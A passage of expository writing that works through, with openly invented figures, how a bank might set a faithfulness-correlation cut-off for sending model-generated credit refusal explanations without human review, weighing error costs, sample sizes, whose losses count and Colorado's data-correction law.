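A refused applicant may not find out for months, if ever. She might pay off a debt that hardly mattered, or fail to challenge a wrong entry in her record. Suppose a wrong letter costs 1,000 dollars on average, counting her losses and the bank's, and that having an employee check the reasons costs 20 dollars. The bank should send a letter unchecked only if the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of the check:

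$$1{,}000(1-p) < 20, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.98$$

To turn these probabilities into a cut-off, the bank has to know how often explanations with a given correlation lead to the right reasons. It could take a sample of past refusals, establish the right reasons by direct tests of the model, and count. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Faithfulness correlation | Letters with the right reasons | Good enough for debugging | Good enough for an unchecked letter |
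|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 93% | Yes | No |
| Above 0.9 | 99% | Yes | Yes |

With these figures, the engineer needs no cut-off, but the bank needs one of 0.9 for its letters. Another bank with the same costs could need a different cut-off, because the percentages depend on the model, the baseline values and the subset size. The bank must also decide beforehand what makes a reason right, including how to treat joint effects, and it needs a fairly large sample. To be 95% confident that at least 98% of the letters in the top row of values are right, it would have to check 149 of them and find no mistakes.

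The answer also depends on whose costs count. If the applicant bears most of the 1,000-dollar cost and the bank expects to lose only 50 dollars, a bank that considers only its own losses would accept any p above 0.60. In the invented table, its cut-off would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A regulator therefore has reason to examine the costs a lender has assumed, even if it doesn't prescribe a cut-off. Colorado's law should reduce the total cost, because applicants who can inspect and correct their data are less likely to suffer from a bad letter. If the cost fell to 400 dollars, the required probability would be 0.95.

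The cheaper a check is, the more confident a bank should be in a letter before skipping it. A bank can replace each factor in turn and rerun its model for a fraction of a cent, and an employee's time adds to the cost mainly when factors interact and the results need interpreting. If a full check cost 10 cents, the bank should skip it only for letters that were more than 99.99% likely to be right. In practice, it should then check every letter and use the correlation only to decide which ones an employee should look at first.
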